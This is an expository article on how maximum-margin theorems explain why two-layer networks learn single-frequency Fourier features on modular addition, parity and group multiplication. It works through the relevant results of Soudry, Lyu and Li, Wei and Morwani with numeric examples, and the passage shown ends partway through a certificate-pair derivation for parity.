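# Maximum-margin theorems as predictions of what neural networks learn on modular addition, parity and group multiplication

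## What do networks learn on modular addition, and what is there to explain?

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number p, the modulus. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Since 2022 the problem has been a standard test case in the study of neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. It is small enough that researchers can work out from the weights how a trained network computes its answers. The network receives the numbers from 0 to p − 1 as unrelated symbols, but researchers have repeatedly found that by the end of training, a typical unit's weights rise and fall across those numbers as a cosine of one frequency.

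Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived this pattern mathematically in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They proved similar results for parity, where the network must tell whether the number of −1s among certain inputs is even or odd, and for multiplication in a group, such as the set of all ways to reorder five objects. Their theorems rest on the principle that, among all networks whose weights have a given overall size, training favours the one that classifies its worst-handled example with the largest margin. They calculated the form of the weights from this principle.

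### The task and the network

Let p be a prime number greater than 2. An input is a pair (a, b) of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the correct answer is a + b mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 5, the pair (3, 4) has the answer 2. There are p² inputs and p possible answers. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in the position of that number and 0 everywhere else. This encoding doesn't indicate that 3 is next to 4. The theorems assume that the network is trained on all p² pairs, with none held out for testing.

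The network has two layers and m hidden neurons. Each neuron carries three lists of p weights: u for the first number, v for the second and w for the possible answers. For the input (a, b) the neuron picks out the entries u_a and v_b, adds them, squares the sum and multiplies the whole list w by the result. Its output is

(u_a + v_b)² w.

The sum of these outputs over all neurons is a list of p numbers, the logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit. The square expands to u_a² + v_b² + 2u_a v_b, and only the last term depends on both numbers jointly, so the network has to use that term to add them. Most networks in practical use apply ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, but the square makes the algebra tractable.

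### Loss, norm and margin

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The cross-entropy loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, and the training loss is the average of these losses over the training data. Gradient descent lowers the training loss by repeatedly adjusting all the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

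Suppose a network of the form above, with three possible answers, handles three examples like this:

| Correct answer | Logits for 0, 1, 2 | Correct logit minus largest wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 2, 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0, 1.5, 4 | 2.5 |

The network's margin is 1.6, the smallest number in the last column. It is the correct answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers, on the example in the data where that difference is smallest.

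At that worst example, the correct answer has a probability of about 0.80, and the loss is 0.22. Multiplying every weight by 1.26 doubles all the logits, because each term in a neuron's output is a product of three weights and 1.26³ ≈ 2. The network's answers stay the same, but the probability rises to 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.04. A network is homogeneous of degree ν if multiplying all its weights by any s > 0 multiplies its output by s^ν. The quadratic network has degree 3. Once such a network gets every example right, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss and raises the margin, so neither the loss nor the margin alone measures how well the weights are arranged.

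Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, works against this growth. In the form that Morwani and colleagues use, training minimizes the average cross-entropy plus λ‖θ‖^r, where θ is all the weights together, ‖θ‖ is their norm, λ is the strength of the penalty and r is a fixed positive power. The most common norm is the Euclidean or L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The theorem on modular addition uses the L2,3 norm, which is computed by cubing the Euclidean length of each neuron's weights (u, v and w in one list), adding up these cubes over the neurons, and taking the cube root.

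The cube in the L2,3 norm matches the degree of the network. Replacing one neuron of length 1 with eight copies of half the length leaves the output unchanged, because each copy contributes an eighth of it. The L2,3 norm also stays at 1, while the L2 norm rises from 1 to about 1.41. A network can therefore spread the same computation over more neurons without increasing the L2,3 norm.

The normalized margin is the margin after rescaling the weights to norm 1. For a network of degree 3, it equals the margin divided by the cube of the norm. If the network in the table has norm 2, its normalized margin is 1.6/8 = 0.2. A network with margin 3 and norm 3 has larger logits but a lower normalized margin, 3/27 ≈ 0.11. A maximum-margin network has the largest normalized margin that its architecture allows on the data, for a stated norm, and γ* denotes that largest value.

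### Waves on five points

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of p numbers as a sum of waves. For a list f with entries f(0) to f(p − 1), its value at frequency k is

f̂(k) = Σ f(x) · e^(−2πikx/p), summed over x from 0 to p − 1.

This is a complex number. Its size measures how much of the wave with k cycles the list contains, and its angle gives the phase, the position of the wave's crest. For p = 5, frequencies 3 and 4 duplicate frequencies 2 and 1. For example, a cosine with four cycles takes the same values on five equally spaced points as a cosine with one. Any list of five real numbers is therefore the sum of a constant, a wave of frequency 1 and a wave of frequency 2. In general, there are (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies apart from the constant.

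| List | Entries at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Size of f̂ at k = 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of frequency 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0, 2.5, 0 |
| Cosine of frequency 2 | 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 | 0, 0, 2.5 |
| One-hot vector | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

A Fourier feature is a list of weights that forms a cosine of a single frequency, with any phase. A one-hot vector, by contrast, contains every frequency with equal magnitude.

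Cosines suit modular addition because cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), taken as the logit of answer c, is largest exactly when c = a + b mod p. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, frequency k = 1 gives the answers 0 to 4 logits of −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the correct answer, 2, leads by 0.69. Frequency 2 gives 0.31, −0.81, 1, −0.81 and 0.31. Both waves peak at the correct answer, but at each wrong answer one is positive and the other negative. Adding them therefore gives the correct answer a logit of 2 and every wrong answer −0.5, which increases the lead to 2.5.

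### What experimenters had found

Interest in the problem began when Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the architecture behind large language models, on part of the table of an operation and tested them on the rest. In one run, on half the table for division modulo 97, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half, and showed very little sign of progress before step 100,000. They used the name grokking for cases where a network learns to answer new examples correctly long after it has fitted its training examples. On one group task, weight decay more than halved the data that networks needed, compared with most other interventions. Plots of the output weights for modular addition sometimes showed the numbers arranged in a ring.

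Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how the network uses the ring. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the pairs for p = 113, with the AdamW optimizer, whose weight decay shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. After about 10,000 passes through the data, the network answered the remaining pairs correctly. Its input weights turned each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies (five in this run), and its middle layers combined these using the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. A weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over those frequencies accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the final logits. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency.

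The description could fit well by coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues also deleted parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent, which is strong evidence that the network used the waves to compute its answers and that the remainder was left over from earlier in training. The course of training supports this. The network first memorized its examples, then gradually built up the wave computation while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped late in training, as weight decay removed the memorized part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes grokking as a competition between a memorizing and a generalizing mechanism that differ in efficiency under weight decay.

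In the same month Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, showed that none of the transformer's machinery is necessary. He took the two-layer network with squares and wrote down weights that solve the task:

u_a = cos(2πka/p + φ₁), v_b = cos(2πkb/p + φ₂), w_c = cos(2πkc/p + φ₃), with φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃.

By the product formulas for cosines, the term 2u_a v_b w_c contains ½cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃). The condition on the phases removes the offset, leaving a wave that peaks at the right answer. All the other terms in the expansion keep a phase. If the network has many neurons at each frequency, with phases chosen at random subject to the condition, those terms cancel on average, and the cancellation improves with width. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that weights of the same kind also work with ReLU, with probability tending to 1 as the network widens.

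Gromov then trained such networks and found approximately these weights, with φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. He used squared-error loss and no weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their transformers without some form of regularization. Squared error is lowest when the outputs equal fixed targets, and widening the margin beyond that does not lower it, so Gromov's runs are early evidence that the waves do not depend on cross-entropy.

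Modular addition is a special case of group multiplication. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to multiply in finite groups, including the group of 120 reorderings of five objects. Irreducible representations describe a group by writing its elements as matrices, and they cannot be split into smaller representations. For modular addition they are rotations, one kind for each frequency. In the study's main network, two representations explained about 85 percent of the variance of the logits. One writes each reordering as +1 or −1, and the other writes it as a four-by-four matrix. Networks trained from different random starting weights settled on different representations, so one could predict the kind of solution but not which representations a network would use.

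The waves also appear when networks train on the full table, with no split between training and test examples, so they need not be a by-product of grokking. All of the work above except Gromov's analytic construction used such a split. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons on the full table for p = 23. Every neuron ended with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports one frequency per neuron, for a network with 1,024 neurons trained on the full table for addition modulo 15.

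### A lookup table is just as accurate

A person can answer the question about the clock by counting up hour by hour, by adding and then subtracting 12, by turning an imagined clock hand, or from memory. In *Where Do Features Come From?*, Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023) open their plain-language account of the theorems with this list and ask which method a trained network uses, and why. This is a real question because the network with squares can add in more than one way. Morwani and colleagues show with an explicit construction that it can also work from memory.

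The memorizing network has 2p² neurons, two for each pair in the table. Take the pair (3, 4) modulo 5, whose answer is 2. In the first of its two neurons, u is the one-hot vector for 3, v is the one-hot vector for 4, and w has the entry ¼ at position 2 and zeros elsewhere. The second neuron has the same u, but v and w have the opposite sign. There are four cases to check:

- On the input (3, 4), the first neuron computes (1 + 1)² · ¼ = 1 and the second −(1 − 1)² · ¼ = 0. The logit of answer 2 is 1.
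- On an input that shares only the 3, the first neuron gives ¼ and the second −¼. The sum is zero.
- On an input that shares only the 4, the squares are 1² and (−1)², and the sum is again zero.
- On any other input both neurons give zero.

Each pair of neurons thus responds only to its own input pair. With all 50 neurons, the network has a logit of 1 for the right answer and 0 for every wrong one on all 25 inputs. Its weight vectors are one-hot up to sign and scale, so their Fourier transforms have equal magnitude at every frequency. The same construction works for any table, including one filled with random answers.

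The wave solution arguably captures a real regularity that the lookup table does not, but this does not explain why training would favor it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes a memorized list, whose length grows with the number of examples, from a genuine pattern, which has a shorter description. Gromov's solution has a short description, since a frequency and two phases fix all 3p weights of a neuron. But gradient descent lowers a loss, and the loss does not include description length. Success on new examples cannot distinguish the two solutions either when training covers the full table, because there are no new examples.

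A better objection is that the memorizing network needs 10,082 neurons for p = 71, while Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500. Their construction shows that this type of network can memorize, but not that one with 500 neurons can. However, other accurate solutions exist at every width where a Fourier network works. If a Fourier network gets every pair right with some margin, adding small enough random noise to its weights changes no answers but leaves a trace of every frequency in every neuron. Scaling up the weights then brings the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero, with or without the noise. Correct answers and a low loss therefore do not explain why each neuron's weights are concentrated on one frequency.

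Training does not always produce that concentration either. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency. Why should training end at waves, with one frequency per neuron, and not at the lookup table or any other network that gets every answer right? An explanation has to identify a property that distinguishes the wave solution from these networks and that training can act on. Morwani and colleagues proposed the normalized margin, which is lower for the memorizing network than for the wave solution.

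## Why should training lead to a maximum-margin network at all?

The training loss, cross-entropy, averages over all examples, while the margin depends only on the worst one, so it is not obvious why lowering the loss should maximize the margin. Most theorists who have connected the two study training without weight decay and work out the direction in which the weights grow. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) instead studies the weights that minimize the loss under weak weight decay, and shows that their normalized margin approaches the maximum as the weight decay goes to zero. The theorems on modular addition rely on this result, which does not establish whether gradient descent finds those weights.

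### How the worst examples take over

The simplest case is logistic regression, a classifier with two classes and no hidden layer. It has one weight vector w and predicts the class of an input x from the sign of w·x. If the label y is +1 or −1, then q = y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right. q is the lead of the correct class over the wrong one, and the smallest q in the data is the margin. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−q)), is cross-entropy for two classes. When q is large, the loss is almost equal to e^(−q).

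With a loss of e^(−q), the pull of an example on the weights also shrinks like e^(−q). Take the leads from the three-example network above, 3, 1.6 and 2.5, and multiply them all by the same factor, as happens when weights grow without changing direction:

| Leads multiplied by | e^(−q) on the three examples | Share of the worst example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050, 0.202, 0.082 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.0025, 0.041, 0.0067 | 82% |
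| 5 | 0.0000003, 0.00034, 0.0000037 | 99% |

As the weights grow, training therefore responds almost entirely to the worst example. This depends on the exponential in the loss. With a loss of 1/q, the pull would be 1/q², and multiplying all the leads by 5 would divide every pull by 25, so the worst example's share of the total pull would stay at 59 percent at every scale.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, turned this observation into a theorem. They assume that some weight vector classifies every example correctly, that the loss has an exponential tail, and that the step size is small enough. There is no weight decay, and training can start anywhere. With the labels absorbed into the inputs, so that the lead on example n is w·x_n, each step of gradient descent moves w in the direction

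Σ e^(−w·x_n) x_n, summed over the examples.

This sum is never zero at a finite w, so the weights grow without limit. If their direction converges, eventually only the examples with the smallest lead contribute to the sum, and the final direction is a combination of those examples with nonnegative coefficients. A weight vector of this form satisfies the conditions for the largest Euclidean margin. Because the problem is convex, any vector that satisfies these conditions has the largest margin.

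The full proof also shows that the direction of the weights converges. After t steps the weights are ŵ log t plus a remainder that grows far more slowly, where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a lead of at least 1. Because log t grows so slowly, the weights take a very long time to approach the direction of ŵ. Soudry and colleagues proved the same for cross-entropy with more than two classes, except on a negligible set of datasets. They also report follow-up work in which losses with polynomial tails did not lead to the maximum margin.

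### From linear classifiers to homogeneous networks

In a neural network the leads are no longer linear in the weights. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends part of the result to this case. The theorem assumes that the network is homogeneous, that the loss has an exponential tail (as cross-entropy does), and that the total loss over all examples falls below a threshold at some point in training. For cross-entropy the threshold can be log 2 (about 0.69). Below it, every correct answer has a probability of more than one half, so the network gets every example right. The theorem describes what happens after that point and does not show that training reaches it.

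The main version of the result concerns gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For smooth networks, Lyu and Li also proved the result for ordinary gradient descent with a small enough step size. This covers the modular addition network of Morwani and colleagues, because networks that square their inputs are smooth. ReLU networks are not smooth, because ReLU has a kink at zero, so only the gradient-flow version applies to them.

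The normalized margin can fall for short periods during training, so Lyu and Li worked with a smoothed version of it. For the loss L = Σ e^(−q_n), where q_n is the lead on example n, the smoothed margin is

γ̃ = log(1/L) / ‖θ‖^ν,

where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean norm of all the weights and ν is the degree of the network. With a single example, log(1/L) is simply q, and γ̃ equals the normalized margin. With N examples it is lower by at most log N / ‖θ‖^ν, a gap that vanishes as the weights grow. At norm 2, the network with leads of 3, 1.6 and 2.5 has a normalized margin of 0.2 and a smoothed margin of 0.137. Doubling all the logits raises this to 0.187, and multiplying them by 5 raises it to 0.1997.

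Lyu and Li proved that under gradient flow the smoothed margin never falls once the loss is below the threshold. Their proof splits the motion of the weights into growth along their current direction and turning at right angles to it. Growth alone cannot lower γ̃. Turning raises it, by an amount that depends on the square of the turning speed. If ρ is the norm of the weights and θ̂ is their direction, then

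d log γ̃ / d log ρ ≥ ν ‖dθ̂ / d log ρ‖².

The smoothed margin cannot exceed γ* for the Euclidean norm, so the direction of the weights cannot keep changing at a steady rate as their norm grows. Lyu and Li used this fact to identify the directions in which training can end.

Their description uses an equivalent form of the margin problem. Maximizing the normalized margin is the same as finding the shortest weights that give every example a lead of at least 1, because a network with normalized margin γ reaches a margin of 1 when its norm is γ^(−1/ν). A KKT point of this problem satisfies all the constraints and also

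θ = Σ α_n ∇q_n(θ), with every α_n ≥ 0 and α_n = 0 wherever q_n > 1.

Here ∇q_n is the gradient of the lead on example n, the direction in weight space that raises that lead fastest. At a KKT point, to first order, no small change to the weights can reduce their norm without lowering at least one of the tight leads. Every limiting direction of training is the direction of a KKT point.

This result does not guarantee that the network's weights settle on one direction. Lyu and Li describe a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. According to *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021), Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky ruled this out for linear and ReLU networks in 2020. Vardi et al. combine the two results to conclude that, once the loss is low enough, gradient flow on such a network converges in direction to a KKT point.

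Many practical networks are not homogeneous, often because they have bias terms, which are constants added to each neuron's input. Lyu and Li found that the normalized margin also rose in an image classifier with bias terms, but they left the proof open. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, credit Cai and colleagues (2025) with an extension to non-homogeneous deep networks, where normalized margins also grow once the loss is small and the weights converge in direction to a KKT point.

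### A KKT point need not be a maximum

A KKT point is automatically the maximum-margin solution for logistic regression, but not for networks. Vardi and colleagues give a counterexample that can be worked through by hand. Their network has two ReLU neurons and computes v₁ReLU(w₁·x) + v₂ReLU(w₂·x). It is trained on two examples, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both in the positive class.

Suppose that neuron 1 initially has a positive input on both examples, neuron 2 has a negative input on both, and v₁ is positive. A ReLU neuron with a negative input outputs zero and receives no gradient, so neuron 2's weights never change and neuron 1 must fit both examples alone. Neuron 1's weights approach the direction w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2, which gives each example a lead of ¼ · 2 · 2 = 1 at a squared norm of 8.

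The weights can be much smaller if each neuron handles one example. With w₁ along (1, ¼) and w₂ along (−1, ¼), both leads can be 1 at a squared norm of about 3.9. Because the network has degree 2, the normalized margin is found by dividing by the squared norm, which gives 0.26 for this arrangement and only 0.125 for the one that training finds. The limit of training is not even a local maximum of the normalized margin, because using neuron 2 slightly already reduces the norm needed to keep both leads at 1. Standard random initialization leads to this outcome with positive probability.

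The shortfall can also be arbitrarily large. If the second coordinate of both examples is 0.01 instead of ¼, the squared norms are 200 and about 4, and the normalized margin is 50 times too small. Vardi and colleagues studied several types of network to determine when the limit of gradient flow must be a maximum of the Euclidean normalized margin. The table lists some of their results for networks without shared weights.

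| Network | Condition on the limit | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected, any depth | None | Global maximum |
| Linear, two layers, possibly with missing connections | No hidden neuron has all its input weights at zero | Global maximum |
| ReLU, two layers, fully connected | None | Not even a local maximum |
| ReLU, two layers | Every hidden neuron has a nonzero input on every example | Local maximum, but perhaps not global |
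| Linear or ReLU, three or more layers, possibly with missing connections | Every neuron has a nonzero input on every example | Not even a local maximum |

None of these results covers the network with squares. However, the lookup table described above shows that the same gap exists there, and a short calculation is enough to check it. Let p be a prime above 3, and let e_i be the one-hot vector for the number i. Subtracting 1/p from every entry of e_i makes its entries add up to zero. For each pair (i, j), with i + j meaning the sum modulo p, give the network a neuron with

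u = s(e_i − 1/p), v = s(e_j − 1/p), w = s(e_(i+j) − 1/p)

and another with weights u, −v and −w. Adding up all 2p² neurons gives the correct answer a lead of exactly 4s³ over every wrong answer, on every input. Choose s so that this lead is 1.

To test the KKT condition, treat the lead over each wrong answer as a separate constraint and give all the constraints the same coefficient. Let F be the sum of all these leads. When the entries of u, v and w each add up to zero, the squared terms cancel and one neuron contributes

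2p Σ u_a v_b w_(a+b), summed over all a and b,

to F. The derivative with respect to u_a is 2p Σ v_b w_(a+b), summed over b, and inserting the weights gives exactly 2ps · u_a. The derivatives for v and w follow the same pattern. The gradient of F is therefore 2ps times the weights themselves, which is the KKT condition with every coefficient equal to 1/(2ps).

This version of the lookup table is therefore a KKT point, although each of its neurons contains all (p − 1)/2 frequencies in equal measure. All its neurons have the same length, so the calculation works for the L2,3 norm as well as the Euclidean norm. For the L2,3 norm, Morwani and colleagues proved that every neuron of a maximum-margin network has a single frequency, so the lookup table falls short of the maximum. Yet all inputs and all wrong answers contribute equally to the cross-entropy gradient at this point, so gradient flow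 that starts there only lengthens the weights, without changing their direction, and the loss falls to zero.

Random starting weights will not match the lookup table exactly, and nothing in the calculation suggests that training would bring them closer to it. But the calculation shows that convergence to a KKT point cannot by itself explain the waves. Morwani and colleagues write that solutions without single-frequency neurons "have lower margin and thus are not reached by training". That inference requires training to find a global optimum, and Lyu and Li did not prove that it does.

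### What very weak weight decay guarantees

Wei and colleagues avoid false optima by considering only global minimizers. Their loss is cross-entropy plus the penalty λ‖θ‖^r, for any norm and any positive r. The network can have any depth or width, as long as it is homogeneous, its output varies continuously with the weights, and it can classify every example correctly. They prove that the normalized margin γ_λ of weights that minimize this loss approaches γ* as λ goes to zero.

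The proof compares two networks of the same size. Let R be the norm of the minimizer, and rescale a maximum-margin network to norm R as well. Both networks now pay the same penalty, so the minimizer must have a cross-entropy at least as low as that of the maximum-margin network. With n examples and l possible answers,

- the cross-entropy of the maximum-margin network is at most log(1 + (l − 1)e^(−R^ν γ*)), because every wrong answer trails by at least R^ν γ*;
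- the cross-entropy of the minimizer is at least (1/n) log(1 + e^(−R^ν γ_λ)), because its worst example alone contributes that much.

For large R, log(1 + x) is close to x in both expressions. Combining them gives, approximately,

γ* − γ_λ ≤ log(n(l − 1)) / R^ν.

The full table of addition modulo 71 has 5,041 examples with 70 wrong answers each, so the numerator is about 12.8. The remaining step is to show that R grows without limit as λ shrinks. If R stayed bounded, the cross-entropy would stay above some fixed positive value. With a weak enough penalty, a large multiple of the maximum-margin network would then have a lower total loss than the minimizer, which is impossible.

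Any direction that the minimizers' weights approach as λ goes to zero must also be that of a maximum-margin network, because the margin varies continuously with the weights. So if every maximum-margin network has single-frequency neurons, the minimizers must come close to having them when λ is small. Morwani and colleagues use this step to connect training to learned features. They restate the theorem as their Theorem 1 and present it as a reason to use maximum-margin networks as a proxy for global minimizers at vanishing λ.

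The theorem applies to any norm and any homogeneous architecture because it doesn't cover how to find the minimizer. A network's penalized loss is generally not convex, so gradient descent may stop somewhere other than the global minimizer. Even the global minimizer usually does not reach the maximum margin at a fixed λ. Soudry and colleagues make this last point about linear classifiers, for which Saharon Rosset and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem in 2004.

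Wei and colleagues also prove a bound for networks that minimize the loss only approximately. If λ is small enough and the loss is within a factor α ≤ 2 of its minimum, the normalized margin is at least γ*/(10α^(ν/r)). With ν = r = 3 and α = 2, this guarantees at least one twentieth of the maximum margin. The bound is useful for their purpose, which was to limit a classifier's error on new data. But it is much too weak to determine the shape of the weights, since a network with a twentieth of the maximum margin need not resemble a maximum-margin network.

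Training provably finds a global optimum in some settings, but these involve infinitely wide networks. Wei and colleagues replace the list of neurons with a continuous distribution over possible neurons, which makes the problem convex. They then add noise to gradient descent, in effect restarting a tiny fraction of the neurons at every step, and prove that this method comes within any chosen distance of the minimum loss in a polynomial number of steps. Their proof requires a neuron's output and the penalty to both grow with the square of its weights. In the modular addition network the output grows with the cube, so the result does not apply. Huang and Li also cite Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach (2020), who show that infinitely wide two-layer networks trained without a penalty end at a maximum-margin classifier within a suitable space of functions. Neither result shows that a network with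 a few hundred neurons will find the maximum margin.

### The optimizer can determine the norm

In Wei and colleagues' theorem, the penalty determines the norm under which the margin is maximized, regardless of which optimizer finds the minimum. Without a penalty, the norm depends on the optimizer's update rule.

A linear classifier with a single training example, x = (2, 1) in the positive class, is enough to show the effect. The gradient always points along (2, 1). Starting from zero weights, three optimizers move in three different directions, and each direction has the largest margin for a different norm:

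| Rule for each step | Direction of the weights | Norm | Largest normalized margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in proportion to the gradient | (2, 1) | Euclidean | 2.24 |
| Move every weight by the same amount | (1, 1) | Largest absolute weight (L∞) | 3 |
| Move only the weight with the largest gradient | (1, 0) | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 2 |

The rule in the top row is gradient descent, which is why the theorems of Soudry and colleagues and of Lyu and Li concern the Euclidean norm. The rule in the bottom row is a form of coordinate descent, which leads to the maximum L1 margin on separable data if the steps are small enough. Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers, is closest to the rule in the middle row. It divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so all the weights move by roughly similar amounts.

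Soudry and colleagues compared Adam with gradient descent on a small two-dimensional dataset with one coordinate stretched by a factor of 20. Both methods classified every example correctly. Gradient descent approached the Euclidean maximum-margin solution, with or without momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one. Adam had not done so after two million passes through the data. This shows that the Euclidean result does not hold for every optimizer, although one dataset cannot establish what Adam does in general.

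Later work has identified some of the norms. According to Huang and Li's survey, Shuo Xie and Zhiyuan Li (2024) showed that AdamW converges to KKT points of a problem that constrains the L∞ norm, and other researchers found related behavior for Adam on separable data. For Muon, a newer optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix, researchers have argued that the relevant norm is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The L∞ result shows convergence only to KKT points, which need not be maxima.

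None of these optimizers is known to favor the L2,3 norm, which Morwani and colleagues chose because it makes the maximum-margin problem easier to solve exactly. They add an L2,3 penalty to the loss so that their theorem applies to training. Nanda and colleagues trained the transformer in which they found the waves without this penalty, and they used AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. If its weights were approaching a maximum-margin solution, it was presumably for a different norm from the one in the theorem.

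Huang and Li used Muon to train two-layer networks on modular addition, with either ReLU or sine activations, and measured their margins. The tasks included adding two numbers modulo 307 and four numbers modulo 53. They normalized the margins by quantities that Muon's spectral norm controls, and used the 0.5th percentile margin instead of the minimum because a few outliers often determined the minimum. As they increased weight decay through a moderate range, the normalized margins grew and accuracy on new examples improved. Stronger weight decay eventually lowered training accuracy. These runs show that weight decay can raise a normalized margin under a different optimizer and norm, but Huang and Li did not compare the margins with the largest possible value.

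## How can the maximum-margin network be worked out exactly?

The maximum-margin problem for a neural network is not convex, so a search through the weights can stop at a KKT point whose margin is below the maximum. Morwani and colleagues instead guess a network and a weighting of the examples, then use both to prove that no network of the same norm has a larger margin. The same proof describes every other network that reaches this margin. By the theorem of Wei and colleagues, minimizers of the training loss approach these networks as weight decay goes to zero.

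Parity is the easiest of the three tasks to work through, because it has only two possible answers.

### Parity on a few relevant bits

An input x is a list of n bits, each +1 or −1. Only k of the bits are relevant, and the correct answer y is their product, which is +1 if an even number of them are −1 and −1 otherwise. Nothing in the input marks which bits are relevant. With k = 2, the answer is +1 when the two relevant bits are equal and −1 when they differ.

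The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron has a list u of n input weights and two output weights, w₊ for the answer +1 and w₋ for the answer −1. The neuron computes the weighted sum u·x, raises it to the power k and multiplies the result by its output weights. It therefore contributes

y (w₊ − w₋)(u·x)^k

to the lead of the correct answer over the wrong one. The lead of the whole network θ on the input x, written g(θ, x), is the sum of these contributions. The margin is the smallest lead over all 2^n inputs.

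Each contribution is a product of k + 1 weights, so the network is homogeneous of degree ν = k + 1. The theorem uses the L2,k+1 norm, which combines the Euclidean lengths of the neurons as the L2,3 norm does, but with the power k + 1 in place of the cube.

### A pair that certifies the maximum

Take k = 2 with no irrelevant bits, which leaves four inputs. Consider two neurons of length 1:

- Neuron A has u = (1, 1)/√3, w₊ = 1/√6 and w₋ = −1/√6.
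- Neuron B has u = (1, −1)/√3 and the opposite output weights.

Neuron A responds only when the bits are equal and neuron B only when they differ. The degree is 3, so halving the cube of a neuron's length halves its contribution. Under the L2,3 norm the cubes must add up to at most 1, and two neurons can share this budget in any proportion:

| Share of the budget | Lead when the bits are equal | Lead when the bits differ | Margin |
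|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |
| All to B | 0 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Half to each | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The even split has the best margin of the three, but other neurons might do better. To rule this out, we can choose a weighting q, which gives each input a nonnegative number so that the numbers add up to 1. (From here on, q denotes a weighting and not a lead.) A network's margin is its smallest lead, and a weighted average is never below the smallest number in it, so the margin is at most the average lead under q. If we can find a q for which no network of norm 1 has an average lead above 0.54, then no network of norm 1 has a margin above 0.54.

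The bound depends on the choice of q. Putting all the weight on inputs with equal bits gives a useless bound, because neuron A alone has an average lead of 1.09 on those inputs. Weighting all four inputs equally gives a bound of exactly 0.54, as calculated below. The even split achieves this margin, so it is a maximum-margin network.

For the general argument, Morwani and colleagues rewrite the largest normalized margin as

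γ* = max over θ, min over q, of Σ q(x) g(θ, x).

The rewriting changes nothing, because the lowest average comes from putting all the weight on a worst example. But it turns the problem into a game in which one player picks a network of norm at most 1 and an opponent picks a weighting. The proof needs a pair (θ*, q*) in which each is the best choice against the other:

1. No weighting gives θ* a lower average lead than q* does. This means that q* puts weight only on inputs where the lead of θ* is smallest.
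2. No network of norm at most 1 has a higher average lead under q* than θ* does.

For any such network θ, it follows that

smallest lead of θ ≤ average lead of θ under q* ≤ average lead of θ* under q* = smallest lead of θ*.

The first step holds for any average, the second is condition 2, and the equality is condition 1. So θ* has the largest margin. Morwani and colleagues call the two together a certificate pair, which anyone can check without knowing how it was found.

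We can also use one pair to describe all the other solutions. Suppose θ̂ is another maximum-margin network. Its smallest lead is γ*, so its average lead under q* is at least γ*. By condition 2, that average is also at most γ*, so it equals γ*. Therefore θ̂ is a best network for q*, and its lead is exactly γ* on every input with positive weight. Any property shared by all the best networks for q* thus holds for every maximum-margin network.

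A certificate pair does not always exist. With only one hidden neuron, two-bit parity has γ* = 0, because the neuron's contribution is y times a quantity whose sign never changes, and y takes both signs. Yet for every weighting, either neuron A or neuron B has an average lead of at least 0.54, so no weighting can prove that the maximum is 0. The method needs a wide enough network, which is why the theorems require a minimum number of neurons.

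### Reducing the problem to one neuron

Condition 2 still asks for the best among all networks, which may have hundreds of neurons. With two possible answers, however, the lead of a network is the sum of its neurons' contributions, and so its average lead under q is the sum of their average leads. Let ℓ_i be the Euclidean length of neuron i, and let M be the highest average lead under q that any neuron of length 1 can have. Rescaling a neuron from length 1 to length ℓ_i multiplies its contribution by ℓ_i^ν, so

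average lead of the network ≤ M Σ ℓ_i^ν.

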